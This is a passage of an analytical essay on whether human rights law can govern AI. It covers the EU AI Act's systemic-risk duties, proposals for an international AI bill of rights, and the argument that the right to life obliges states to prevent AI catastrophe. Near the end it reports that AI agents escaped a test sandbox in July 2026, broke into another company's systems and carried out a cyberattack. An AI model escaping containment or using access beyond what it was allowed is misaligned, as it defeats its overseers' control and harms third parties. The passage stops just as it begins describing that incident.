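The missing standards only partly explain this timetable. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, yet the duties on their developers went ahead, with a voluntary code of practice as a guide to compliance. A reasonable practical explanation is that a handful of large developers can work from a code more easily than thousands of employers, banks and town halls. Still, the delay affects the Act's main safeguards for individual job applicants and asylum seekers.

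### Why legislators did not simply extend the rights assessment

The rights impact assessment would be a poor fit for a frontier model that might help a stranger make a pathogen. A developer who tried to complete it would have to describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, but the dangerous use would be one that nobody intended. The developer would also have to identify the groups likely to be affected, which would be everyone, and explain what the deployer will do if the harm materialises, when it might be too late to do much. Nothing in the form would prompt the developer to find out whether the model can actually provide the help, which is what the regulator most needs to know and what the systemic-risk duties address first.

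The EU's legislators used human rights law in the AI Act but still gave the Act a second regime for catastrophic risk, with a different trigger, duties and supervisor. This is fairly good evidence that a commitment to rights does not by itself produce rules for such risk.

The evidence has limits. The split exists partly because a general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a classification by use would miss it even if discrimination were the worst harm it could cause. The legislators also did not clearly separate violations of rights from catastrophic harms. The definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions bias and threats to privacy alongside weapons, so a developer that tested its model only for help with pathogens would be ignoring part of the law.

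### Are the rights only decoration?

Some scholars doubt that rights drive even the rest of the Act. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (also known as *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*), Mei and Sag (2025) argue that EU rules on AI are risk management expressed in the language of rights. They dispute the widespread academic view, which they associate above all with Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023), that Europe regulates technology out of a commitment to fundamental rights.

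They offer a historical explanation instead. European institutions grew out of efforts to prevent war between states, integrate their economies and hold a divided continent together, so EU regulators value stability and try to contain disruption. In their view, rights serve that purpose as instruments and as "rhetorical cover". They support this by comparing EU and American law on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. They argue that the rights label gives EU rules unearned legitimacy and implies that countries with other rules care less about rights, but they do not conclude that the American approach is better.

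Much in the AI Act supports them. In the opening recital of the Omnibus, legislators describe the Act's aims as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The study of impact assessments likewise finds that the duties on providers of high-risk systems mainly serve the internal market and the free circulation of AI products. Legislators also postponed rules that protect people from wrongful decisions about jobs, loans and benefits, because they decided that rising compliance costs made the original date unjustified. They wrote that the reforms would not lower the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with 16 months in which those rules do not apply.

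The bans fit the theory less well. Reducing the error rate of software that detects boredom in staff would not make it lawful for an employer to use, although one would expect it to under pure risk management. Institutional stability also seems an implausible main reason for the ban on fake intimate images of identifiable people, since legislators justified it by citing the victims' dignity, integrity and private life.

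Mei and Sag also draw too sharp a contrast between protecting rights and managing risk. They treat risk management and the balancing of interests as signs that rights are not the real motive, but human rights law has always involved a good deal of both. The three-part test is a way of balancing interests, and the duty to protect requires states to act on foreseeable harm, which means assessing risks.

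The Framework Convention is a Council of Europe treaty, not an EU law. Its stated aim is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not regulate a market. Yet its most practical article sets out a "risk and impact management framework", with measures graded by severity and probability. If negotiators who began with rights also adopted risk management, its presence in the AI Act is little evidence of whether the Act's drafters were sincere about protecting rights.

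Mei and Sag are persuasive about what other countries should conclude. A parliament in Kenya or Brazil considering copying the AI Act should ask whether the Act's threshold and procedures work. Wide ratification of the UN Covenants lends authority to the aim of protecting people, but not to the choice of 10^25 floating-point operations as the threshold.

### Justifying a law and designing it

Defenders of a rights foundation can accept nearly all of this and reply that a right can justify a law without supplying its technical method. The right to health gives a state good reason to license medicines, but a treaty need not specify how many patients a drug trial needs. Similarly, a duty to protect life could justify testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, while engineers and biologists designed the tests.

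The ninth ban shows that this division of labour can work. Legislators drew on rights considerations to determine whom it protects, why consent matters and how far it may restrict expression. They drew on engineering for the safeguards, giving examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

The reply is sound but proves little, because nearly any safety law protects someone's life or health and could be justified the same way. A better test is whether legislators would have written anything differently if they had not considered human rights. They clearly would have written the ninth ban and the impact assessments differently, but it is hard to find a line in the four systemic-risk duties that would change. A government concerned only with public safety could have adopted all four duties, and several US states have passed frontier AI laws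 without relying on human rights treaties.

Rights could still affect how a regulator applies those duties, for example by protecting the privacy of users whose conversations a developer monitors for misuse. They also give a reason to revise the threshold if dangerous models turn out to need fewer than 10^25 operations to train. Finding out whether they do requires people who can test the models.

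The Framework Convention's preamble provides for further instruments on specific issues. Once the parties have brought the Convention into force, they could add one on frontier models without waiting for a new global treaty.

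## Proposals for an international AI bill of human rights

The drafters of the Council of Europe's AI treaty considered adding a detailed list of rights for people affected by AI, but dropped it because they did not think governments would agree. Shany (2025), who heard this from people who took part in the negotiations, argues in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* for drawing up an international list anyway.

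Shany once chaired the UN Human Rights Committee, according to the University of Oxford's podcast transcript *AI and Human Rights* (2025). Shany thinks AI calls for new rights as well as updated interpretations of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Other supporters of human rights law would rather let courts and expert committees apply the existing treaties case by case.

### One right, several readings

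The disagreement is partly about legal certainty, meaning whether people can tell what the law requires of them. In *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Lane (2022) borrows the term "application uncertainties" for doubts about whether and how existing law covers a new technology, actor or activity. Victims need to know when they have a claim and where to bring it. Governments need to know where their duties end when a public body uses a private company's software, and companies need to know which standards apply to a particular system.

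Both Covenants prohibit discrimination, but neither specifies how a bank should test its lending software for it. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for loans, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay. The software has no data on anyone's ethnicity. It approves 540 of the 600 in group A, 320 of the 400 in group B, and nobody who would default.

If the right only forbids using ethnicity as a reason, the software complies. If the right requires that reliable borrowers in both groups have the same chance of a loan, the software fails, because it wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them in group A and 20 per cent in group B. It also fails if the right requires similar approval rates, because the bank approves 54 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B. Reducing wrongful refusals in group B to 10 per cent would raise that group's approval rate to only 36 per cent.

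*The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) argues that human rights law can supply authoritative definitions of contested terms such as fairness and equality. The law helps in the bank's case because it covers indirect as well as direct discrimination, so leaving ethnicity out of the data is not a complete defence. Whether the difference is lawful also depends on whether the bank has an objective reason for it and whether the harm is proportionate. But a regulator would still have to decide which of the two gaps matters and how large it may be.

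Lane examined 99 laws, strategies and guidelines from before June 2022 to see whether they answer such questions. The binding ones dealt almost exclusively with privacy and data protection, and few of the documents contained concrete human rights standards for companies. Some ethics guidelines explained how to achieve transparency or accountability in more detail than human rights law does, which weakens the case for preferring human rights law for its precision. Lane also found no international judgments on AI and human rights. The European Court of Human Rights has since ruled on facial recognition in Glukhin v. Russia, but that case also largely concerned privacy.

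This is good evidence of the problem but not for Shany's solution. Lane thinks a single instrument on AI and human rights is neither possible nor desirable, and calls for better coordination among the many existing ones.

### What Shany would add

Human rights treaties usually contain between ten and thirty substantive provisions. Each provision defines a right, sets out the state's obligations and often specifies when the state may restrict that right. Shany finds that rules on AI rarely match this level of detail. The Council of Europe treaty is written in general terms, while the EU's AI Act gives long technical instructions, often without identifying the right at stake.

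Shany thinks existing rights cover many of the harms from AI, but some only in part. For example, a defendant can demand reasons from a court, but nobody has a general right to know how an algorithm reached a decision, especially when a private company runs it. Freedom of thought forbids taking full control of someone's mind, but it is much less clear whether it also forbids software that exploits a person's weaknesses to sell them something.

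Shany proposes seven rights:

| Proposed right | Closest existing rights | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | Benefits of science, health, education | Affordable, safe and reliable systems, with a choice between them where possible |
| Privacy protection | Privacy | Safeguards in the design; less reliance on users' consent |
| Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness | Non-discrimination | Tests for unequal results; protection beyond the traditional categories |
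| Transparency and explainability | Fair trial, access to information | Notice that an algorithm is in use; fuller disclosure when the stakes are high |
| Freedom from algorithmic manipulation | Freedom of thought and opinion | Limits on impersonation, deceptive design and subliminal messages |
| A human decision and human-to-human interaction | Fair trial, ban on degrading treatment | A way to avoid or challenge purely automated treatment |
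| Accountability for harm | Effective remedy | Duties for everyone from designers to users; adapted liability rules |

Most of these seven rights elaborate on rights that people already have. The right to a human decision is the clearest candidate for a new one. All seven can be restricted, in most cases under the three-part test.

### A right to a human decision

If a welfare agency's software stops a woman's disability benefit, she could argue under the Covenants that the decision was discriminatory or arbitrary, or that she had no effective remedy. But if the software made no mistake, treated her like everyone else and gave clear reasons, the Covenants offer her very little, because they contain no general right to have a person decide. Shany's proposal would still give her access to a human decision-maker.

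The proposed right covers decisions with significant consequences, such as those on immigration, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not the contents of a social media feed. It also covers recommendations that officials routinely follow, so an agency could not avoid it by having a clerk approve every output. Automated parking tickets could be acceptable if drivers have an effective appeal. In criminal cases, even the defendant's consent would not justify leaving the decision entirely to software. The part on human interaction applies to sensitive relationships, such as between doctor and patient or teacher and student. AI could assist the doctor or teacher but should not replace them against the patient's or student's wishes.

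Several legal systems already have a similar right. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but Shany finds its exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent too generous. The African Union's Malabo Convention on data protection has a comparable rule, and a 2021 Chinese privacy law lets people reject fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. This overlap makes the proposed right easier to present as a global standard than most of the others.

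Shany gives two kinds of reason for a right to a human decision. The first is that AI systems can be unreliable, biased and opaque. This reason will carry less weight wherever they become more accurate than the officials they replace. The second is dignity. Shany argues that software reduces a person to data and cannot feel empathy, and that living under a machine's authority may be humiliating. Better software would not resolve this objection, though people will disagree about how much it should count against a faster or more accurate decision.

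The proposed right would add less in practice than its name suggests. Shany would accept an automated decision if the person could easily appeal to a human who can really reconsider it, and OHCHR already asks governments for much the same thing. The woman whose benefit was stopped would gain a right she could claim everywhere, whether or not her government had followed OHCHR's advice.

### A declaration or a treaty

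Shany tested the proposal in four consultations with research centres at Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria. Participants broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely and that states would probably dilute any text they adopted. They were only slightly more hopeful about adding AI protocols to regional human rights treaties.

Shany therefore recommends starting with soft law. An international organisation, a professional association or a group of universities could adopt a declaration fairly quickly. Courts could then use it to interpret existing treaties, and states could turn it into binding law when political conditions allowed. One model is the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the United States has since abandoned. It set out five rights, each with a rationale and practical examples.

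The most famous precedent Shany cites is the Universal Declaration, which was preceded by a declaration that H. G. Wells helped draft in 1940, when agreement between governments looked hopeless. A more modest precedent is the Charter of Human Rights and Principles for the Internet. According to *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights*, civil society groups and academics did most of the drafting, which lasted from 2007 to 2011. That is a long time for a non-binding text that mainly interprets existing rights, and an AI bill that took as long would describe systems several generations out of date.

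In their white paper *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) argue for a binding treaty and support a draft called the Munich Convention, which came out of a summit in July 2024. IEAI's *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* describes the draft as a synthesis of ideas from more than 50 experts.

The Munich proposal covers more than Shany's. It would require states to prohibit AI uses that inherently conflict with human rights law, to hold multinational companies accountable for harm abroad, and to address abuses in the supply chain. Kriebitz and Corrigan cite child labour in Congolese cobalt mines and the treatment of data labellers in Kenya. A right to an explanation would not help with either of these abuses. The treaty would also protect collective rights, particularly those of indigenous peoples. A special rapporteur would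 investigate new risks, and states would update the text regularly.

Kriebitz and Corrigan say their main aim is to apply existing rights to AI rather than create new ones. Yet their treaty would oblige states to let people opt out of AI systems, understand decisions that affect them and contest unjust results. It would also include "neurorights", which protect the mind against technology that reads or alters brain activity. Chile added a right of this kind to its constitution in 2021, and its Supreme Court ruled on it two years later. A new right can therefore reach a court quickly, at least when a single country adopts it. In practice, the two white papers differ more over how soon to make new rights binding than over whether to write them.

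They also draw opposite conclusions from American policy. Kriebitz and Corrigan treat the United States' withdrawal of its executive order on AI as a reason to agree on a common minimum standard quickly. Shany cites American hostility to AI regulation as one reason for pessimism about a treaty. Shany's reading seems more realistic, since a minimum standard without the United States would not cover many of the leading developers. The two plans differ less at the start, because Kriebitz and Corrigan would begin with a non-binding General Assembly resolution.

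### The case for leaving the treaties alone

Proposing a new right can weaken existing ones. Shany reports that human rights advocates fear that admitting a gap in existing law will make that law harder to rely on in the meantime. In the SyRI case, for example, the claimants successfully challenged a secret algorithm under the right to private life. If a UN body had recently announced a new right to algorithmic transparency, the government could have argued that the right to private life did not include it.

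Shany answers that the list would complement existing law, not displace it. Saying so in the text would help, but a government's lawyers could still cite the list as evidence that the older treaties lack these rights. It would be safer to present most of the seven rights as interpretations of existing ones and call a right "new" only where nothing comparable exists.

Another worry is "rights inflation", the idea that each new right weakens the others. Human rights law has survived considerable expansion, however. States adopted a separate treaty for people with disabilities in 2006, and the UN General Assembly recognised a right to a healthy environment in 2022. A better test of a proposed right is whether it gives people something they could not already claim. The right to a human decision passes this test, but a general right of access to AI looks weaker because Shany derives much of it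 from existing rights to health, education and the benefits of science.

Su warns that greater detail can lead governments and companies to mistake meeting a set of indicators for respecting rights, and to stop arguing about the underlying problem. In the loan example, a bank that had to report only its error rates might equalise them without asking why so few people in group B could afford to borrow.

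Some people Shany consulted preferred to rely on judges, scholars and rules for particular sectors. Shany replies that elected or representative bodies have a better claim to make new law, and that judges who stretch old rights too far can provoke a political backlash. Judges also get few chances to rule, partly because private companies develop most AI. These are fair points, but the democratic argument fits poorly with a first text that a professional association or university could adopt. Shany presents the seven rights as an invitation to public deliberation, so their democratic authority would depend on that deliberation taking place.

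A declaration would also not solve the problem of enforcement. Shany acknowledges that choosing soft law largely avoids the question of how to bind companies. According to the white paper, some major AI companies have only very general human rights policies and tend not to offer independent complaints procedures. A clear list of rights would give customers, investors and campaigners specific demands to make, but companies could still refuse them.

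In a comment published by the University of Oxford (2025), Shany still argues for acting now, because safeguards may be too expensive or even impossible to add later. This argument is persuasive for systems that governments are buying now and will use for decades. It supports an early declaration more than a treaty, which might arrive after those systems are in place.

### What the proposals say about catastrophic risks

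Shany's white paper does not discuss loss of control or weapons uplift. Its examples of "catastrophic mistakes" are an AI system that operates on the wrong organ and one that gives away all of a person's assets.

The omission is striking because Shany's survey of existing AI rules has a section on safety, which quotes a 2023 agreement between governments to work on testing frontier AI. Safety is the only one of the survey's seven themes that does not become a proposed right. Shany treats it mainly as a quality that AI systems should have when people get access to them, and the remaining right on the list is accountability.

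Kriebitz and Corrigan come slightly closer. They discuss autonomous weapons, note that automation can reduce human control, and warn that new research could make dual-use technologies (with peaceful and harmful uses) more accessible. But the main text of their white paper does not cover an AI system that its operators cannot stop, or one that helps someone make a biological weapon. Their examples of uses to prohibit include cybercrime and sexual deepfakes, but not weapons development.

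Both proposals contain provisions that a government could adapt. The Munich treaty's regular updates could add new prohibitions. Shany's right to accountability includes testing before launch. Shany would not make such preventive duties depend on a particular victim's claim, so they could apply before a disaster harmed anyone.

The right of access could make it harder for a government to withdraw a dangerous model. The right applies only to systems that are reasonably available and cleared for use, so a regulator could refuse to clear a model that gave detailed help with pathogens. Shany also allows restrictions where a use carries unacceptable risks to society. But if the danger was discovered after release, a government would have to show that withdrawing the model was necessary and proportionate, possibly while experts still disagreed about how much help the model gave.

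## The argument that the right to life obliges states to prevent an AI catastrophe

The proposed bills of rights largely leave out AI catastrophes. But in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Most states accepted that right when they joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. If the argument works, those states have this duty now and don't need to negotiate a new treaty first.

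The argument has considerable legal support, but the law supports a more modest duty than campaigners for a halt to AI development would want.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Experts disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity, so states that waited for proof might act too late. Druzin and colleagues therefore start from the precautionary principle, as OHCHR does for high-risk uses of AI. The best-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, calls for cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that it has become a general principle of international law, because treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety also use it.

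Relying on the precautionary principle is probably the least secure step in the argument, and the paper cites the authorities against it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that the principle applies only to the environment.

Lawyers also disagree about what precaution requires. On the weakest reading, it only permits a government to regulate before the evidence is complete, which would help defend AI safety rules against a trade complaint but would not oblige any government to adopt them. On the strongest, a developer would have to prove a product safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI because developers hold most of the relevant information, but accept that it lacks sufficient international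 support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

The argument requires only the middle position that precaution is part of a state's duty of due diligence. An international tribunal adopted this position for deep-sea mining in 2011, when it held that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks".

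Critics object that AI's benefits are close to certain and the danger is speculative. In reply, Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. This fairly answers anyone who insists on a strict cost-benefit analysis. However, the right to life also gives states reason to fight malaria and tuberculosis, and a rule that delayed an AI-designed treatment would lead to deaths too. The fact that a catastrophe would be irreversible favours caution, but how much caution depends on how likely each outcome is.

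They also derive a duty to cooperate from the same principle. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from starting up a nuclear fuel plant across the Irish Sea. The judges held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them. By analogy, states would have to cooperate on AI before they agreed on how dangerous it is. But the judges did not stop the plant, and governments could likewise discuss AI for years without restricting it.

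Proponents argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate dangerous activities as a precaution. A state must assess the risks of such an activity and have rules for its licensing, operation, security and supervision, whether a ministry or a private company runs it. If an AI system kills people, the state must investigate and prosecute those responsible. Druzin and colleagues would hold developers more responsible if they went ahead knowing they could not predict what their system would do.

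Human rights law also offers somewhere to bring the claim, because several human rights bodies already hear complaints, and climate campaigners have used them. In other areas of international law, it is often hard to find a tribunal with jurisdiction.

### Foreseeable threats and immediate risks

The argument relies heavily on *General comment No. 36*, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 interpretation of the right to life. Under this interpretation, states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies, and can violate the right even if nobody dies. They need only take reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them.

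The Committee does not define "reasonably foreseeable" or discuss general-purpose AI. It asks states to plan, where necessary, for disasters such as massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. It also opposes developing and using autonomous weapons unless it is clear that their use would respect the right to life. That puts the burden of proof on the government, but only for weapons. The Committee calls for precaution in a paragraph on the environment, where it asks states only to "pay due regard" to the idea.

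Druzin and colleagues extend precaution to AI by arguing that courts should interpret a right so that it protects people in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, the lead author of the general comment, who later proposed an AI bill of rights. Shany compared ignoring the causes of a violation to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. The argument is sensible, but it could support extending the right to almost any danger, so it does not settle how much evidence a court should require.

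The European Court of Human Rights began with a stricter test. In Osman v United Kingdom (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The judges held that a state fails in its duty if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. The family lost on this point because the judges did not accept that the police should have recognised such a risk in time.

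The Court is more demanding of states when the danger comes from an industrial activity. In Öneryıldız v Turkey (2004), it found a violation of the right to life after methane exploded at an Istanbul rubbish tip and killed 39 people in the slum next to it. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that the duty covers dangers that have not yet materialised. The duty existed before the explosion, though the Court ruled on it only afterwards.

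People who sue before any accident have a harder case. In Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland (1997), residents near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review its operating licence. The European Court held that they had no right to that review because they had not shown that the plant put them in serious, specific and, above all, imminent danger. The ruling concerned access to a court, not the right to life, but the facts are uncomfortably similar to those of an AI claim.

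A hypothetical example shows how these tests differ from ordinary risk analysis. Suppose a planned AI model has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected toll of 80 million, and a cracked dam has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing this winter and killing the 200 people in the village below, an expected toll of 100. The dam is a much easier legal case. A judge could list the villagers, read the engineer's report and order the government to act. The AI case has no identifiable victim because everyone faces the same danger, and the risk may not count as immediate if the catastrophe is ten years away.

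The 1 per cent risk should still count as "real" if someone could establish the figure. Britain's safety regulator treats an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that industry may impose on a member of the public. If the 1 per cent fell within a single year, it would be a hundred times that limit. The duty may also apply when no specific victim can be identified. In Mastromatteo v Italy (2002), a case about prisoners on release who killed a passer-by, the European Court accepted that a state can owe protection to the public at large, although it found that Italy had not failed in that duty.

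### What the climate cases decided

Climate change is the closest precedent for a global danger that lies largely in the future and comes mostly from private business. The climate rulings give some support to a person bringing a claim over AI, but less than their reputation suggests.

In Teitiota v New Zealand, Ioane Teitiota complained to the UN Human Rights Committee after New Zealand deported him to Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific state. In a decision published in 2020, the Committee accepted that he could bring the claim and that climate change might one day make such deportations unlawful. But it found no violation, partly because Kiribati and other countries still had 10 to 15 years to protect the population before the worst effects arrived.

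The Committee reasoned similarly in Billy v Australia (2022), brought by islanders from the Torres Strait. Druzin and colleagues cite that decision as evidence that a threat need not be imminent. The Committee did consider a threat 10 to 15 years away, but the distant date counted against the islanders, who won on their rights to home life and culture and lost on the right to life. Someone who could show that a dangerous AI system was two or three years away would have a better case.

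In KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members argued that weak climate policy exposed them to deadly heatwaves. By 16 votes to 1, the European Court found a violation of Article 8, the right to private and family life, which it read as including protection from the serious effects of climate change on life and health. Switzerland had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit on emissions, and had missed an earlier target. The judges did not decide whether Switzerland had violated the right to life, but they indicated that a claim under that right would require a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that was reasonably close in time.

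The Dutch Supreme Court went further in the Urgenda case (2019), when it upheld an order that the government cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It relied on the right to life as well as Article 8, and held that a risk can be "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm will come only in the long term. If other courts read Osman this way, the uncertain date of an AI catastrophe would be much less of an obstacle.

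In July 2025, the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, cooperate with one another and regulate private emitters. It added that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay. Some of these duties come from customary law, so they apply even to countries that leave the climate treaties. But the advisory opinion is not binding. The judges could rely on several climate treaties and on scientific reports whose main findings governments had approved line by line, whereas AI has no comparable treaty or body of agreed evidence. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could eventually supply the evidence, but it has only just begun work.

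### Who could sue, and which state

Human rights bodies generally reject complaints on behalf of the public at large. In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee rejected a complaint by more than 6,500 Dutch citizens about the deployment of nuclear-armed cruise missiles, ruling that they were not victims of an actual or imminent violation. Like a claim about an AI catastrophe, their complaint concerned an uncertain chance of an enormous disaster that threatened everyone.

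KlimaSeniorinnen offers a way around the victim requirement. The four individual women did not qualify as victims, because the European Court required intense personal exposure and a pressing need for protection. But the judges let the association sue on behalf of its members. An AI safety group could ask for the same treatment, though it would have to persuade the Court to extend a rule that the judges tied to the special features of climate change. The group could point out that AI shares some of these features, such as complex evidence and decisions that burden later generations.

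Druzin and colleagues also think a state clearly has obligations to people abroad, and the UN Human Rights Committee agrees where a company's activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on life in other countries. Northeastern University's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) calls this arguably an expansion of the law. Lawyers usually ask whether the state controls the person, while the Committee asks whether it controls the person's enjoyment of the right.

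The United States objected to that reading while the Committee was drafting it. The European Court has not adopted it for climate change. On the day of the KlimaSeniorinnen ruling, the court rejected a claim by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries because those countries had no jurisdiction over them.

Jurisdiction matters less in a global catastrophe, because residents of the developer's own country would be among the victims and could sue at home. It matters more in a limited disaster, such as an AI-run cyberattack that begins in California and shuts down hospitals in Nairobi.

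In practice, the most important states are the hardest to sue. China is not a party to the Covenant. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life is also customary law, but customary law has no complaints procedure. The United States does not accept complaints from individuals, though it does accept them from other states that have made the same commitment. But governments have almost never used such procedures, and the Committee could only try to broker a settlement and report on the facts.

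European claims look more feasible. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British association could argue, first in the domestic courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights, that the government supervises the company too loosely. Dutch judges may be the most receptive, given the Urgenda ruling. The Dutch government licenses exports of machines used to make the most advanced chips, although it has little power over the American companies that train models on those chips.

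The right-to-life argument is hard to extend to future generations. Druzin and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. The right to life does not cover that loss, because the Covenant protects individuals, and people who are never born cannot claim to have lost their lives. The UN Human Rights Committee mentions future generations only in its paragraph on the environment.

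The gap hardly matters for a sudden catastrophe, since whatever protects people alive today also protects their descendants, but it would matter for a gradual loss of control whose worst effects came after everyone now living had died.

### Causation and disputed odds

A claimant has to connect the state's failure to the danger. Suppose, in the example, that a licensing system would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The system would reduce expected deaths by 8 million, but nobody could identify any particular person it had saved.

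The European Court's approach to causation is flexible enough to allow for this. A state can be held responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, even without proof that acting would have prevented the harm. In Tătar v Romania (2009), a case about cyanide pollution from a gold mine, the Court found a violation of Article 8 even though the family had not proved that the pollution made the son's asthma worse.

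Governments will also argue that if they restrain their own developers, someone else will build the same system. Switzerland made a similar argument about its small share of global emissions, and the judges rejected it. But the comparison is imperfect, because every tonne of carbon Switzerland avoids slightly reduces warming, while stopping one AI company may only delay a catastrophe if a competitor in another country finishes the same model a year later. A delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to make the model safer. The duty to cooperate is important here because a joint limit would prevent more than a national one.

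The disagreement over probabilities is harder to overcome. Druzin and colleagues observe that experts generally agree the risk is above zero, but that cannot be enough, since almost no risk is exactly zero. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war. They say the same respondents put the odds of AI causing an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, but that figure appears to come from a different survey. Both figures reflect opinions about future systems, whereas the Turkish authorities had an expert report on a particular rubbish tip.

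A claimant's best response is that foreseeability depends on what a government knew, and that some governments have acknowledged the danger. In 2023 the US government listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the long-term risks in its AI research plan. The same year Britain's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These statements would make it harder for either government to argue that nobody could have foreseen the threat.

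An official can acknowledge that a catastrophe is possible without knowing whether it is likely enough to justify an expensive remedy. The uncertainty should therefore affect what a state must do more than whether it must act. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. If experts had evidence for a risk of that size, it would easily justify requiring developers to test their models, report dangerous incidents and admit inspectors. Stopping the whole industry would be much harder to justify, given the medical and economic benefits people might lose.

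### What a court could order

Courts usually let governments choose how to protect life. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court could ask whether Switzerland had a carbon budget and had met its targets, but AI has no equivalent number. A judge could tell whether a regulator exists and has the power to inspect a developer, but would struggle to decide whether its tests are good enough or which result should stop a model's release. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others.

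A court would therefore find it easiest to rule against a state that hosted frontier developers and had no meaningful oversight of them. France could cite the systemic-risk duties in the EU's AI Act in its defense. The claimants would then have to show that the Act was clearly inadequate, which is more a technical argument than a human rights one.

The right to life seems to require states to investigate a credible danger and supervise the companies creating it. That would be an improvement wherever a government relies on voluntary promises. But the right does not yet set a safety threshold or impose a general duty to halt development.

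### The lawsuits so far

No claimant appears to have tested the argument before a human rights court or a UN committee. The recent American lawsuits against frontier AI developers rely on consumer, business and nuisance law.

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), is based on a California business statute. The nonprofits also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and quote company leaders on AI's potential to destroy civilisation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit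 With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same court four days later (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses nuisance law as well as the same business statute, and describes a July cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents as "entirely foreseeable".

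Florida's Department of Legal Affairs had already sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. In September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, seeking among other things to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal.

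Business law lets these plaintiffs sue the developers directly and ask for a binding order, while a human rights claim would have to go through the government and generally could not rest on the Covenant in an American court. To have standing, the nonprofits still have to show that they lost money or property, though the attorney general does not. If any of these courts finds that a developer should have foreseen a dangerous loss of control, the finding could help someone who later argues that the government should have foreseen it too.

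States could also test the argument without a victim by seeking an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly requested the court's climate opinion in 2023, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, and it could ask a similar question about AI. Nobody would have to prove standing, and the judges could address every state's duties at once, including those of the United States and China. The Assembly made the climate request without a vote, but a request about AI would probably be more contentious, since its members split in November 2026 over Russia's much milder text.

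## Loss of control: the 2026 sandbox escape and the call for red lines

The right-to-life argument is about a catastrophe that may never happen. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion apparently injured nobody, but it was a small-scale loss of control at a frontier developer. Human rights law is easier to test on a real event like this than on hypothetical extinction.

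### What happened

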